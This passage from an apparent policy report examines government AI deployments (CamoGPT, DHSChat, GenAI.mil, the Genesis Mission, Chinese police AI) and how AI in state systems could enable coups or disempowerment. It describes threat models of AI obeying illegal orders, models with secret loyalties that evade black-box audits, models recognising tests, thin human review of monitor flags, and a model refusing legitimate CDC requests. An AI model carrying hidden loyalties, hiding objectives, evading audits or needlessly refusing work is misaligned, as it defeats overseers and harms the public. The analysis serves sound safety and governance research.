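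In June 2025 DHS barred the Coast Guard, which is part of the department, from using commercial chatbots for work. Its members could use only CamoGPT, NIPRGPT and DHSChat (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on Using Generative AI tools*). They could enter personal details, law-enforcement material and sensitive security information into DHSChat, but the Air Force at the time forbade users to enter personal details into NIPRGPT. The two government-run chatbots were at similar levels of technology but had access to quite different information because different departments wrote the rules.

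DHSChat's advantage didn't last. MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026), a Coast Guard notice from July, lists DHSChat, Gemini on GenAI.mil and Microsoft's Copilot Chat as the approved tools. It calls DHSChat "the mandatory, and safest, choice" for sensitive data, but later recommends any of the three approved tools for sensitive or law-enforcement data. By then, the ban on commercial models had lasted at most 13 months, and two of the three government-run tools had dropped off the list.

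The same notice announces Ask Hamilton, a Coast Guard assistant that will connect to internal tools to fill in forms and update records. This is third-level access, more than the notice describes for the commercial chatbots. But Ask Hamilton was still "coming soon" in July, while the commercial products were in daily use.

### How quickly people took them up

Dividing each system's users by its months in service gives a rough measure of the speed of adoption.

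| System | Users | Period | Average new users a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoGPT | 75,000 | About 16 months | About 4,700 |
| NIPRGPT | 700,000 | About 18 months | About 39,000 |
| GenAI.mil | 1.6 million | Six months | About 267,000 |

CamoGPT had the highest access of the three and the fewest users. But NIPRGPT was open to every service and Hegseth ordered the whole workforce onto GenAI.mil, so this doesn't prove that access is unimportant. The figures also can't show that people preferred better models, because NIPRGPT reportedly ran some of the same ones. An order from the top and a budget for three million people would have helped any product, but the Pentagon's leaders chose to put them behind commercial models. Some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system.

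The Pentagon is also moving data from a state tool to commercial models. It is closing GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and CDAO is feeding the tool's data into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. GAMECHANGER had access to the right documents, but the private model could do more with them.

The Army is still building applications. Its newer prototype, Victor, draws on the Army's own operational data, according to IBTimes UK. Projects like this suggest that agencies will keep writing software around models when most of the value comes from their own records.

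### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a much larger attempt at state direction. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Energy Department in charge. Its aim is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department contributes 17 national laboratories with about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, and its nuclear security agency handles the classified AI work (Jamison 2026, *The Genesis Mission*).

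Private companies supply much of the rest. The partners include Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, AMD and Nvidia, and the faster research the department hopes for depends on access to the companies' supercomputers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Darío Gil, who directs the mission, also wants to train models on data from the laboratories' simulations, which could eventually produce AI that the state fully controls.

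In the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, the state for now directs the questions and the data more than the models. The mission started with 26 national challenges and now has 33, including the design of weapons components with AI agents, FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* reports. Its platform offers researchers laboratory datasets, simulation agents and a "Model Access Gateway" to leading models. In a July 2026 video, the department promised that users could pick a model, generate a key and start working with "no waiting on procurement", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Any partner institution, including private businesses, will be able to access the platform with a single login.

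The platform therefore lowers barriers for company models and researchers as much as for the state's own. An outside firm that joins the mission could get national-laboratory data more easily than an official in another department could by asking for it. Access comes from the state's sponsorship and seems to depend little on who trained the model.

Genesis has grown quickly in commitments and awards. Twenty federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and the Defense Department expects its share to rise from over $200 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. NASA joined in July and has 150 petabytes of data, according to Taveau's *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery* (2026). On October 8 the Energy Department announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million. Together with six smaller awards, these brought the first year's total to 297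 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

The Genesis Mission has less to show in working systems. The executive order required a demonstration of the platform by the middle of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The department roughly met that deadline with a recorded video, shown after several delays. In November, Gil was denying reports that his office had diverted research money to Genesis, and he had spent months asking Congress for more funding, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. It is too early to tell whether the mission will work. It also offers little evidence about the use of AI with tax files or intelligence, because most of its data is scientific and few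 laws restrict how agencies may share the results of a physics simulation.

### China's hold over its developers

China's leading AI developers are mostly private too, but the state has much more power over them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. It also lets intelligence agencies ask them for whatever help the agencies need. An agency could cite the law when asking a developer for user records or early use of a model.

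The scope of the duty is uncertain because the law doesn't list what agencies may demand. The law doesn't put officials in charge of training, so being subject to it doesn't by itself make a company government-controlled. But a Chinese company that refused a request would have little hope of winning in court, as Anthropic did before Judge Lin, because the Communist Party controls the courts. State-backed investors also hold small stakes with special rights in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies.

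China's military buys AI from many suppliers outside the state-owned defense industry, so state control may not be the main thing that gives a supplier access to military systems. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and their research institutes were the leading contractors, but they had many competitors, including civilian universities and newer companies that reported no state ownership. The study relied on public notices, so it leaves out the most secret purchases, where state-owned firms may do better.

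State ownership seems to help in China, but private firms aren't shut out. The country's legal system may be part of the reason, because a government that can compel a private supplier to cooperate and keep quiet about it has less need to own one.

The Chinese state has also used models from DeepSeek, a private company that grew out of a hedge fund and released the open model R1 in January 2025. Within weeks, Shenzhen's Futian district had introduced about 70 "AI employees" built on DeepSeek's models for office work such as drafting and checking documents, with human staff responsible for them. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The official had an interest in making the company look dangerous, and a mention in a tender shows only what an office wanted to buy. Still,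 local and military offices evidently adopted a private model quickly once it was good enough.

An agency can use an open model without signing a contract or asking the developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had done this with an early version of Llama, a model from the private American company Meta, to build a tool called ChatBIT. The Chinese and American armies had thus both built in-house systems on Meta's models, though Meta had planned neither system.

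### What private firms gain from government data

A state laboratory might also expect an advantage from training on the state's data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines how far private firms can share in that advantage. It studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, which police use for surveillance and to deter protest.

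A company that wins a police contract may get to train its software on police video. If it can reuse the trained algorithm, or what it learned from the footage, it can also make better products for shops and banks. But a government contract also brings money and prestige, and either could explain why a firm produces more software afterward.

To isolate the effect of the data, the economists compared data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones, classifying them by how much surveillance video each police agency could collect. In an invented example, firms with data-scarce contracts go from four commercial products to seven, and firms with data-rich contracts go from four to ten. Both groups got the money and the prestige, so those can account for an increase of three. The data-rich firms' other three new products are the estimated effect of the additional data. The actual design is a triple difference,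 which adds a third comparison.

The economists found that data-rich contracts led firms to develop significantly and substantially more commercial software than data-scarce contracts did. The result depends on the assumption that the two groups of firms would otherwise have developed alike. That assumption could be wrong if police forces with many cameras were also more demanding customers, since a firm would then learn more from working with them regardless of the footage it received.

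With that caution, the study is good evidence that a private firm can gain from state data without coming under state control. It is weaker evidence about language models, because facial recognition needs the kind of images that police cameras record, while developers of language models get most of their training text elsewhere. The 2025 contracts also seem to give the American companies mainly knowledge of the military's needs, rather than training data.

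### Capability against access

A system's usefulness to an office depends on how many tasks the office may give it and how many of those it does well. For example, an office might have 100 routine tasks, 60 of which involve personal data. If its in-house model is allowed to work on all 100 but does only half of them well, it completes 50. If a commercial model does 90 percent of its tasks well but is allowed to handle only the 40 without personal data, it completes 36, so the office should use its own model.

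If the security officials then approve the commercial model for some of the personal data, it overtakes the in-house model once it may work on 56 tasks, since 90 percent of 56 is just over 50. A state system that relies on easier access therefore has to keep most of that advantage, or its users will leave while it still has more access than the commercial model.

The cases fit this account unevenly.

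| Case | Did government operation or ownership bring easier access? | Was the model weaker than commercial ones? | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | No | Not clearly | No |
| CamoGPT | Yes, to the secret network | Probably | Yes |
| DHSChat | Yes, for a time | Not at launch | Only on access |
| Genesis Mission | Yes, but partners share it | It offers commercial models | No |
| China's military suppliers | Probably, for state-owned groups | Unknown | Partly |

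CamoGPT is the clearest fit. The Army used it early on with secret material, running open models, and moved ordinary users to commercial models when it could offer those securely. Even here the evidence is incomplete, because the Army hasn't published a test of CamoGPT against its replacements, and the cost of running a chatbot for the whole service may have influenced the move as much as quality did.

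NIPRGPT doesn't fit this pattern, because it had plenty of users and no special access. It closed because the Pentagon wanted one system for everyone. DHSChat shows that a department will sometimes trust its own system with more data than commercial products, but may extend the same trust to those products within about a year.

No state in these cases trained its own leading general-purpose model, and none of the systems had the power to make binding decisions or direct force. A state-built model as capable as the best commercial ones could do better than CamoGPT, but it would cost far more than a team of eight. American agencies have so far found it easier to make a company's model secure than to build a good one themselves.

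## How does access to state systems concentrate power?

An AI with access to state systems can concentrate power by doing work for a ruler that used to require other people's cooperation. A president who wants an opponent arrested without lawful grounds needs officers to make the arrest, jailers to hold the prisoner and clerks to process the papers. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a reporter.

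Dictators work under the same constraint. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. It can't antagonize those forces too much, or do too much harm to the population they come from, because they might overthrow the government or stand by while somebody else does. The constraint also applies after a successful coup. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, recalls that a military regime in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule.

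An AI that only drafts or searches leaves most of this constraint in place, because officials still decide whether to act on its output. The constraint weakens once the AI can act inside agency systems, and it weakens most when the AI makes binding decisions or directs force.

### Singular loyalty

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how this could end in a seizure of power. It argues that advanced AI would let one person or a small group take over a state, even an established democracy. It describes secret loyalty and exclusive access, which matter most for the people who run AI projects, and singular loyalty, in which an AI openly obeys one person or a small group above the law or the institution. A head of state has little need to hide such an arrangement. Davidson imagines a president declaring it appropriate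 for the government's AI systems to be loyal to him.

Singular loyalty develops in steps, and the early ones can look harmless. In the first step, AI systems replace staff. An official who uses a model only as an assistant can still refuse, so the danger comes only when the model takes over her job. Forethought expects governments to automate partly for good reasons, such as better services and lower costs, and militaries to automate because their rivals do.

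Someone then has to decide whose orders the AI follows. No single person decides this for human staff, whose loyalties come from oaths, training, conscience and the fear of prosecution. An AI's developers can write down its priorities and train them into every copy. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be "slavishly loyal" by default, and it expects public pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the military. But a leader has real authority over the institution and can cite that authority to justify demanding obedience.

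The law may be unclear in a crisis. Suppose a legislature votes to remove a president, who calls the vote invalid and orders troops to close the building. The attorney general says the order is lawful, and a judge says it isn't. A human officer can delay and find out what other officers intend to do. An AI system follows whatever rule its developers gave it for doubtful orders. If it obeys every order that isn't plainly illegal, the president wins. But a system that refuses every order that isn't plainly legal could let a general paralyze the army during an invasion by raising legal doubts about its orders. Forethought admits that it is hard to specify behavior that reliably prevents coups without making the AI less useful for other purposes. It also warns that leaders could use AI to help write legal justifications that persuade military systems to comply.

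By the end of this process, refusal has stopped being a check because the staff who might have resigned, leaked the plan or ignored the order no longer work there.

American law may not prevent this. Davidson told AXRP that it might currently be legal to program military robots to follow the commander in chief. He thinks the Constitution's design clearly counts against a robot army that obeys the president without checks, but he isn't confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one, because nobody wrote it with robot armies in mind. Existing practice is also a poor precedent. Forethought notes that today's military AI systems only follow instructions, while their human operators are responsible for making sure the orders are legal. If robots replace those operators and the military keeps the same design, nobody will check whether the orders are legal.

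### Why a few units can be enough

In Forethought's military scenario, tension rises between two powers, and officials under great pressure to deploy AI-controlled robots quickly buy them to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander in chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that make a coup possible.

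One objection is that militaries automate slowly. Forethought expects them to be cautious but thinks competition will overcome this, particularly once AI speeds up weapons research. Evidence from the United States in 2026 supports both sides. Army Cyber Command keeps a person in the loop for all its AI agents, yet its commander is already asking how to relax the guardrails. A largely automated army still looks distant, though, because defending a network is very different from replacing an infantry battalion, and nothing suggests that today's autonomous drones could do a soldier's whole job.

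A coup doesn't need the whole army, however. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others will do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can't easily tell during a coup whether it will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Most therefore want to join whichever side they expect to win, whatever they think of the government.

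This explains why coup leaders rush to the radio station. If they can announce victory before anyone contradicts them, each commander has reason to think that the others have accepted it. Davidson describes another tactic from the book, in which the plotters call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present has already agreed. If nobody objects, the claim becomes true. In the attempts that Singh studied, success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to look as if they were already in charge. This doesn't prove that the broadcasts cause success, since plotters with more support can also capture radio stations more easily. Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst, praises the book's data and its case studies of Ghana, which draw on Singh's original research.

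Automated units would make it easier to create the expectation of victory. Human commanders may doubt a general who promises the support of three human battalions, but they will plan around three robot battalions that a president demonstrably controls. Davidson thinks that controlling 10 percent of the military's AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent responded to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. A rule requiring AI systems to stand aside when the law is unclear would give a coup leader the inaction he needs, even though it may seem cautious.

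Singh's evidence comes from human armies, and robots might also make a coup harder. In Davidson's account of the theory, soldiers go along with the apparent winner partly because nobody wants to kill members of their own military. They would have less reason to hold their fire if the units outside parliament were machines. Coups are very rare in robust democracies, where soldiers are strongly committed to the constitution and expect the same of each other. A president there would have to automate some units openly while the army still consisted mostly of such soldiers.

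### Ten units and one model

Whether an illegal order succeeds can depend heavily on what the AI will refuse. In an example with invented numbers, a president gives an illegal order that succeeds only if all ten units involved carry it out. The units decide independently, and each human unit has an 80% chance of obeying.

| Who receives the order | Calculation | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
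| Ten human units | 0.8¹⁰ | About 11% |
| Two human units and eight AI units, each AI unit obeying with probability 0.99 | 0.8² × 0.99⁸ | About 59% |
| Two human units and eight AI units that share one model, which refuses nine times in ten | 0.8² × 0.1 | About 6% |

Each human unit would probably obey, but the order usually fails because the ten chances of refusal add up. Replacing eight of the units with obedient machines removes most of those chances, so the order becomes more likely to succeed than to fail. The two remaining human units are almost the only check. *N*, the number of people whose agreement the president needs, falls by eight commanders and all their soldiers.

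If the eight AI units run the same model, they refuse or obey together. If that model refuses this kind of order nine times in ten, the president has worse odds than with an entirely human force. Automation could therefore make a coup harder, but that protection depends on a single set of weights. Anyone who can retrain the model to obey 99 times in 100 could raise the president's chance from 6 percent to about 63 percent without persuading any commanders.

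The example is too simple because it assumes that human units decide independently. On Singh's account, they watch each other. If all ten human units moved together, the order would succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 11 percent, which is why plotters work so hard to create a shared expectation.

A coup leader may also need only a few units to act while the rest stand aside. Suppose any two of the ten are enough and each human unit obeys with probability 0.1. With an all-human force, his chance of success is about 26 percent. If he replaces just two of the ten with AI units that each obey with probability 0.99, his chance rises to about 99 percent. If those two share a model that refuses nine times in ten, it falls to about 27 percent. Where a few units are enough, a model that reliably refuses does little more than return his chance to that of an all-human force, because it doesn't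 stop human units from obeying.

What a model refuses can matter more than who owns it. A state-built model that refuses illegal orders protects a legislature better than a company's model trained to have the "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon requested in a version of its contract with OpenAI. But control of the AI affects who decides what it refuses. When a state directs a model's development, the officials who give the model orders may also supervise the people who train it. A company's engineers work outside the chain of command, so at least in principle the president also needs their agreement. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic narrows this difference because it lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier for training its model to refuse certain tasks.

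### Automating government offices

In Forethought's civilian scenario, which requires no robots, a popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and run only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. The press protests and officials resign, but he replaces the officials with AI systems and pressures the courts into letting him continue.

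The result may be an executive coup, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power one at a time, so there may be no single day on which it happens. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks such leaders now need supporters, and so have to justify each move plausibly. AI staff would remove much of that need.

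AI also lets a government fully use powers it already has. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack the people to enforce them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax agency may legally audit any of ten million taxpayers, but its 1,000 auditors can each complete only 20 audits a year, or 20,000 in total. If a model can do the audits, the agency can examine all 300,000 people who donated to the opposition and leave the president's donors alone. Each audit could be lawful on its own. A human auditor might notice that all her cases came from the same donor list, but a model that refuses only obviously illegal orders might carry out every audit, because the abuse lies in the choice of targets and the model may see only one file at a time.

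Losing human discretion matters most in bodies that exist to restrain the executive. Forethought gives the example of electoral commissions, where replacing officials with loyal AI would remove a check as well as a source of delay.

Institutions resist such changes. Career officials at the Social Security Administration resigned rather than give DOGE the agency's data. Resistance can also come from ordinary bureaucratic caution, as when the Army blocked the Air Force's chatbot. A president who wanted loyal AI in every agency would meet many such obstacles.

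The Social Security case also shows a weakness in this defense. The officials' resignations left vacancies, and the administration needed only one compliant person to fill the post that mattered. Mass resignations normally hurt a government because it has to find and train replacements, but they would hurt a government with capable AI staff much less. Resistance is therefore most effective before an agency automates, while the agency still depends on the people who object.

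### Are the systems reliable enough?

Forethought stressed in April 2025 that its scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of that time. They involve AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military planning and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Some evidence from 2026 still supports the objection that AI isn't reliable enough for this. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, even though he had a commercial incentive to praise it. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with a model that refused legitimate requests.

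The objection is weaker for office and network work, where AI agents such as the Army's were already doing real jobs in 2026. If the allegations about the Accenture contractor are true, the commercial agent inside a Pentagon system could do the work but wasn't reliable enough to trust, since it appears to have exposed passwords. Such systems still need supervision, but one supervisor can oversee a growing amount of their work.

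A ruler can also use less reliable AI for political control than a robot army would require. A general can't use a system that fires on his own troops one time in fifty, but a ruler who wants to frighten the opposition can tolerate one that wrongly stops one benefit payment in fifty. The people who lose their payments have trouble appealing, and the mistakes may frighten them further. The civil servants who would object to those mistakes are the people the AI replaces.

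### Protest and facial recognition in China

Chinese police were using much simpler AI for political control years before the current language models appeared. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether local unrest leads the police to buy more facial-recognition AI and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. Three of the four economists behind it also wrote the study of how Chinese firms gain from police video.

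The researchers combined two sets of records. In a database of events drawn from news reports, they found 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, counting protests, political demands and threats. They also matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and identified 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. In one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

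The economists compared prefectures, the administrative areas one level below provinces. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), its purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

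A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to separate the effect of unrest from that of wealth. When unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a prefecture also has an incident, which creates differences in unrest unrelated to wealth. Unrest explained by the weather had a larger effect, raising purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

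Showing that the software works is harder. The police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. The economists instead compared how much unrest increased in weather that favors it, across prefectures with different amounts of police AI. When a prefecture's accumulated purchases were one standard deviation higher, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. For example, if such weather brought eight extra incidents to a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it would bring about six to a prefecture one standard deviation above the average. Cameras alone made no difference, but where the police had bought them along with the software, the economists say the weather's effect fell by half, though their basic estimates imply a drop of about 60 percent.

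A year after buying the software, police departments also hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This leaves fewer patrol officers who might choose not to act against a neighbor they recognize in a crowd.

Some rival explanations fit the evidence badly. Purchases of AI by public hospitals, banks and schools had no comparable effect on unrest, so the result doesn't simply reflect well-run places buying new technology. Past unrest didn't change the effect of the weather either. But only the weather was random, not the purchases, so police forces that bought a lot of AI may have tightened control in other ways that the study didn't measure. The main estimate is also imprecise. Its simplest version meets only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance, though it does better after adjustments for population.

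The measure of unrest depends on news coverage in a country that censors the news. The economists answer that local unrest is not a main target of the censors, and that counts from Radio Free Asia were very similar. They also don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. The study covers one country under one-party rule, and the same software could have a smaller effect where courts can stop its use or voters can remove the officials who bought it.

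Even with these limits, the study is the best evidence that AI in state systems can reduce a government's need to win people's cooperation. It also suggests that privately developed AI can have this effect. The police bought their systems from companies, and 1,095 firms received at least one contract. This large market helped the state suppress protest. It also improved the technology, since two years after their first contract from an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software products, including more for commercial customers.

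### When a state stops needing its citizens

The Chinese police wanted to prevent protest, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens could also lose their influence over the state if nobody stages a coup or plans to take that influence from them.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that people influence a government in two ways. They vote, petition and sue, and they also do things the state needs, such as paying taxes, staffing its offices, serving in the army and, for the most part, obeying the law without being forced. The second kind of influence may matter more, even in a democracy. The paper cites historical work arguing that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A state that no longer needs those workers and soldiers has less reason to keep providing schools and political rights.

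AI could replace each of these contributions separately. If AI systems do most of the work in an economy, taxes on their output can replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons can replace soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and break up protests before they grow. If AI also drafts and interprets laws, those laws may become too complex for people to use without its help.

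No leader has to want this outcome. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with other countries and to save money. Kulveit and colleagues add that some would like staff who don't form power bases of their own. Elections could continue, and politicians would still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI to write them and to explain what existing law requires. Public services might improve, which would make it harder to persuade voters that anything was wrong.

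The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, a government funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it has less need to bargain with everyone else. Forethought uses the same comparison to argue that citizens would have less power to resist a coup if taxes from AI projects funded the government.

The strength of the comparison depends on how oil affects politics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of a "token tax" on AI, claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services while the rulers have shared little political power. This suggests that citizens whose government doesn't need them may lose their influence and still live comfortably. Norway was a democracy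 before it found oil and has remained one, so rich democracies may keep their institutions after they stop depending on citizens' taxes, at least for a few decades.

*Position* recommends that governments pass the token tax early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a government that relied mainly on revenue from the tax would be in much the same situation as one that relies on oil revenue. The tax would help citizens only if they also kept control over how the government spent the money.

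The change in taxation has barely begun. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of American national income has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, so a government that neglected its workers would still soon run short of money. The change in policing is further along, if the Chinese results are right.

The argument also leaves open who would gain the power that citizens lose. A general strike or a tax revolt can stop a policy today, so a government needs the acquiescence of the people who could organize one. If AI keeps the economy and the tax offices running during a strike, the government no longer needs their acquiescence, and *N* falls. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which major decisions are out of the hands of "citizens and even politicians", because nobody understands the AI systems that carry them out. People would then lose power without any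 small group of rulers gaining it.

This slower process depends somewhat on who controls the AI. An oil state usually owns its oil, and a government that owned its AI systems could likewise collect the income directly. A government that taxed a private developer would still need that developer to keep operating and to pay, so the company's leaders would be among the few people whose cooperation the state still needed.

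## Could company leaders gain power without the state's access?

Company leaders mostly could not gain power without access to state systems in the scenarios researchers have worked out so far. Forethought describes three ways the head of an AI company might come to control military force: the military could adopt weapons that are secretly loyal to him, he could hack the military's AI systems, or he could build his own army. The first two are possible only if the state has already put AI in charge of weapons. An ambitious chief executive would therefore want AI inside state systems almost as much as a president would.

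### The official and the executive

The chief executive of a leading AI company can use the best AI before anyone outside the company, but soldiers, judges and tax clerks have no duty to obey him. A president who wants to seize power already commands the army and the police, and most people accept that he has some right to give orders, though he may not have the best AI.

| | Head of state | Chief executive of a leading AI company |
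|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Legal command of forces and agencies, and their data | First use of the most capable AI, and control over its training |
| Missing piece | The best AI, and AI that obeys him personally | Armed force, and any claim to govern |
| Who could object | Judges, legislators, officers, civil servants, the AI's developers | Employees, directors, auditors, rival companies, the state |
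| Likely warning signs | Demands that government AI put his orders first; dismissal of officials who object; pressure for models without safeguards | Leaders who use the best models unmonitored; AI that replaces the staff who train and check models; a widening gap between internal and released models |

Each warning sign can have an innocent explanation. A company might hold back a model because it is dangerous, and a president might dismiss an official for incompetence.

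Davidson told AXRP that a company has exclusive access to its best AI by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in its development to get the same access. But the company would have to hide any loyalty it built into the systems it sold, and the plot would fail if the loyalty were discovered, whereas a president can argue in public that military AI should obey the commander in chief. Davidson saw considerations on both sides and did not say which kind of coup was more likely.

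He put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might depend on two uncertain steps, each with a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent. He then wondered whether to add the presidential and company routes together. The inputs are so rough that the estimate shows only that he takes both routes seriously.

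It looks easier for a president to obtain a company's AI than for a company to obtain an army, because the government has legal powers over companies, and they have no comparable legal means of obtaining military force. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers, and Hegseth had earlier threatened to make the company supply Claude on his terms.

### Secret loyalty

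A model has a secret loyalty when it advances the interests of a particular actor, its principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Kwon and colleagues use this definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* and list executives at AI companies among the possible principals. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. This separates it from misalignment, in which a model ends up with goals its developers did not intend.

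The definition of loyalty concerns what a model does, so a model that favors the same person across separate conversations can be loyal without remembering any of them. This answers a commenter on the post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, who doubts that the word "loyalty" fits because AI applications lack a person's continuity over time.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely they operate, from narrow ones that produce one fixed action in one specific circumstance to broad ones that make the model continually judge whether it can help its principal and choose how. A coup would probably require a fairly broad loyalty, since a plotter can't foresee every situation in which he will need the AI's help.

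Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to give AI systems secret loyalties. In April 2025, doing this to a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that other employees would probably have noticed. If AI takes over the research, a chief executive may be able to do it without human help. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so a loyalty in a company's internal systems could carry over into products it later sells to the military. If the military inspects only the finished product, the inspection might come too late.

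AI already does much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, gives figures that the companies have published. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and staff read about 50 of them.

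Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI that pursues its own goals, but having fewer human witnesses would also help a dishonest executive. They report that senior people, including chief executives, still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. This offers some protection against a rogue AI, but it doesn't protect against a chief executive who abuses that authority.

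The plan would still be hard to carry out. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might expose a loyalty years later by applying a new test to a stored copy of the model. A general-purpose model also wouldn't directly control every drone and tank. It would have to help design hundreds of specialized systems, all of which would have to stay under the plotters' control while military contractors reviewed the designs. Armed forces already look for foreign tampering, and the same checks might catch a domestic plotter. Davidson suggested that, for most of AI's development, a company might therefore judge the risk of getting caught too high, but he also said it is hard to predict how easy such loyalties will be to detect.

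The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, also suggested that an executive who can make an AI pretend to serve everyone while really serving him should worry that it is only pretending to serve him too. Even a one-in-twenty chance of this, Filan said, might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, and that people would probably be able to give an AI hidden loyalties deliberately before an AI could deceive its makers on its own. He conceded that a plotter would have to spread his AI faster than he otherwise would, so a fear of misalignment might make him hesitate.

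The evidence since then favors Filan somewhat. Pistillo and colleagues say that the leading companies cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned, and that models are getting better at recognizing tests. A plotter therefore couldn't be sure that his AI would serve him. That doubt might deter a careful plotter, but it would not protect the public from a reckless one, whose coup could succeed before his AI turned on him.

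### What audits have found

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. When Forethought reviewed the subject in April 2025, researchers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. Results from 2026 are less reassuring.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing methods on 56 language models that researchers had given hidden behaviors and trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model, which the auditor of a real product might not know. Some tools that worked well on their own gave the investigator little help. It did best with black-box tools, which examine only a model's answers, though tools that look inside the model sometimes helped.

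Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already give open-weight models simple secret loyalties that black-box audits fail to detect. Even the best available tool can miss the hardest cases. Pistillo and colleagues cite a related failure, in which standard alignment tests could not distinguish a company's production models from models that researchers had intentionally trained to be misaligned, such as one called "Hacker-Opus".

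The more likely an audit is to catch a real problem, therefore, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose that one model in 100 has a secret loyalty and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 60 percent of secret loyalties, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. If it catches only 10 percent, the chance falls only to about 0.9 percent. Nobody knows how often an audit would catch a loyalty that a leading company has worked hard to conceal, because the known test cases come from researchers.

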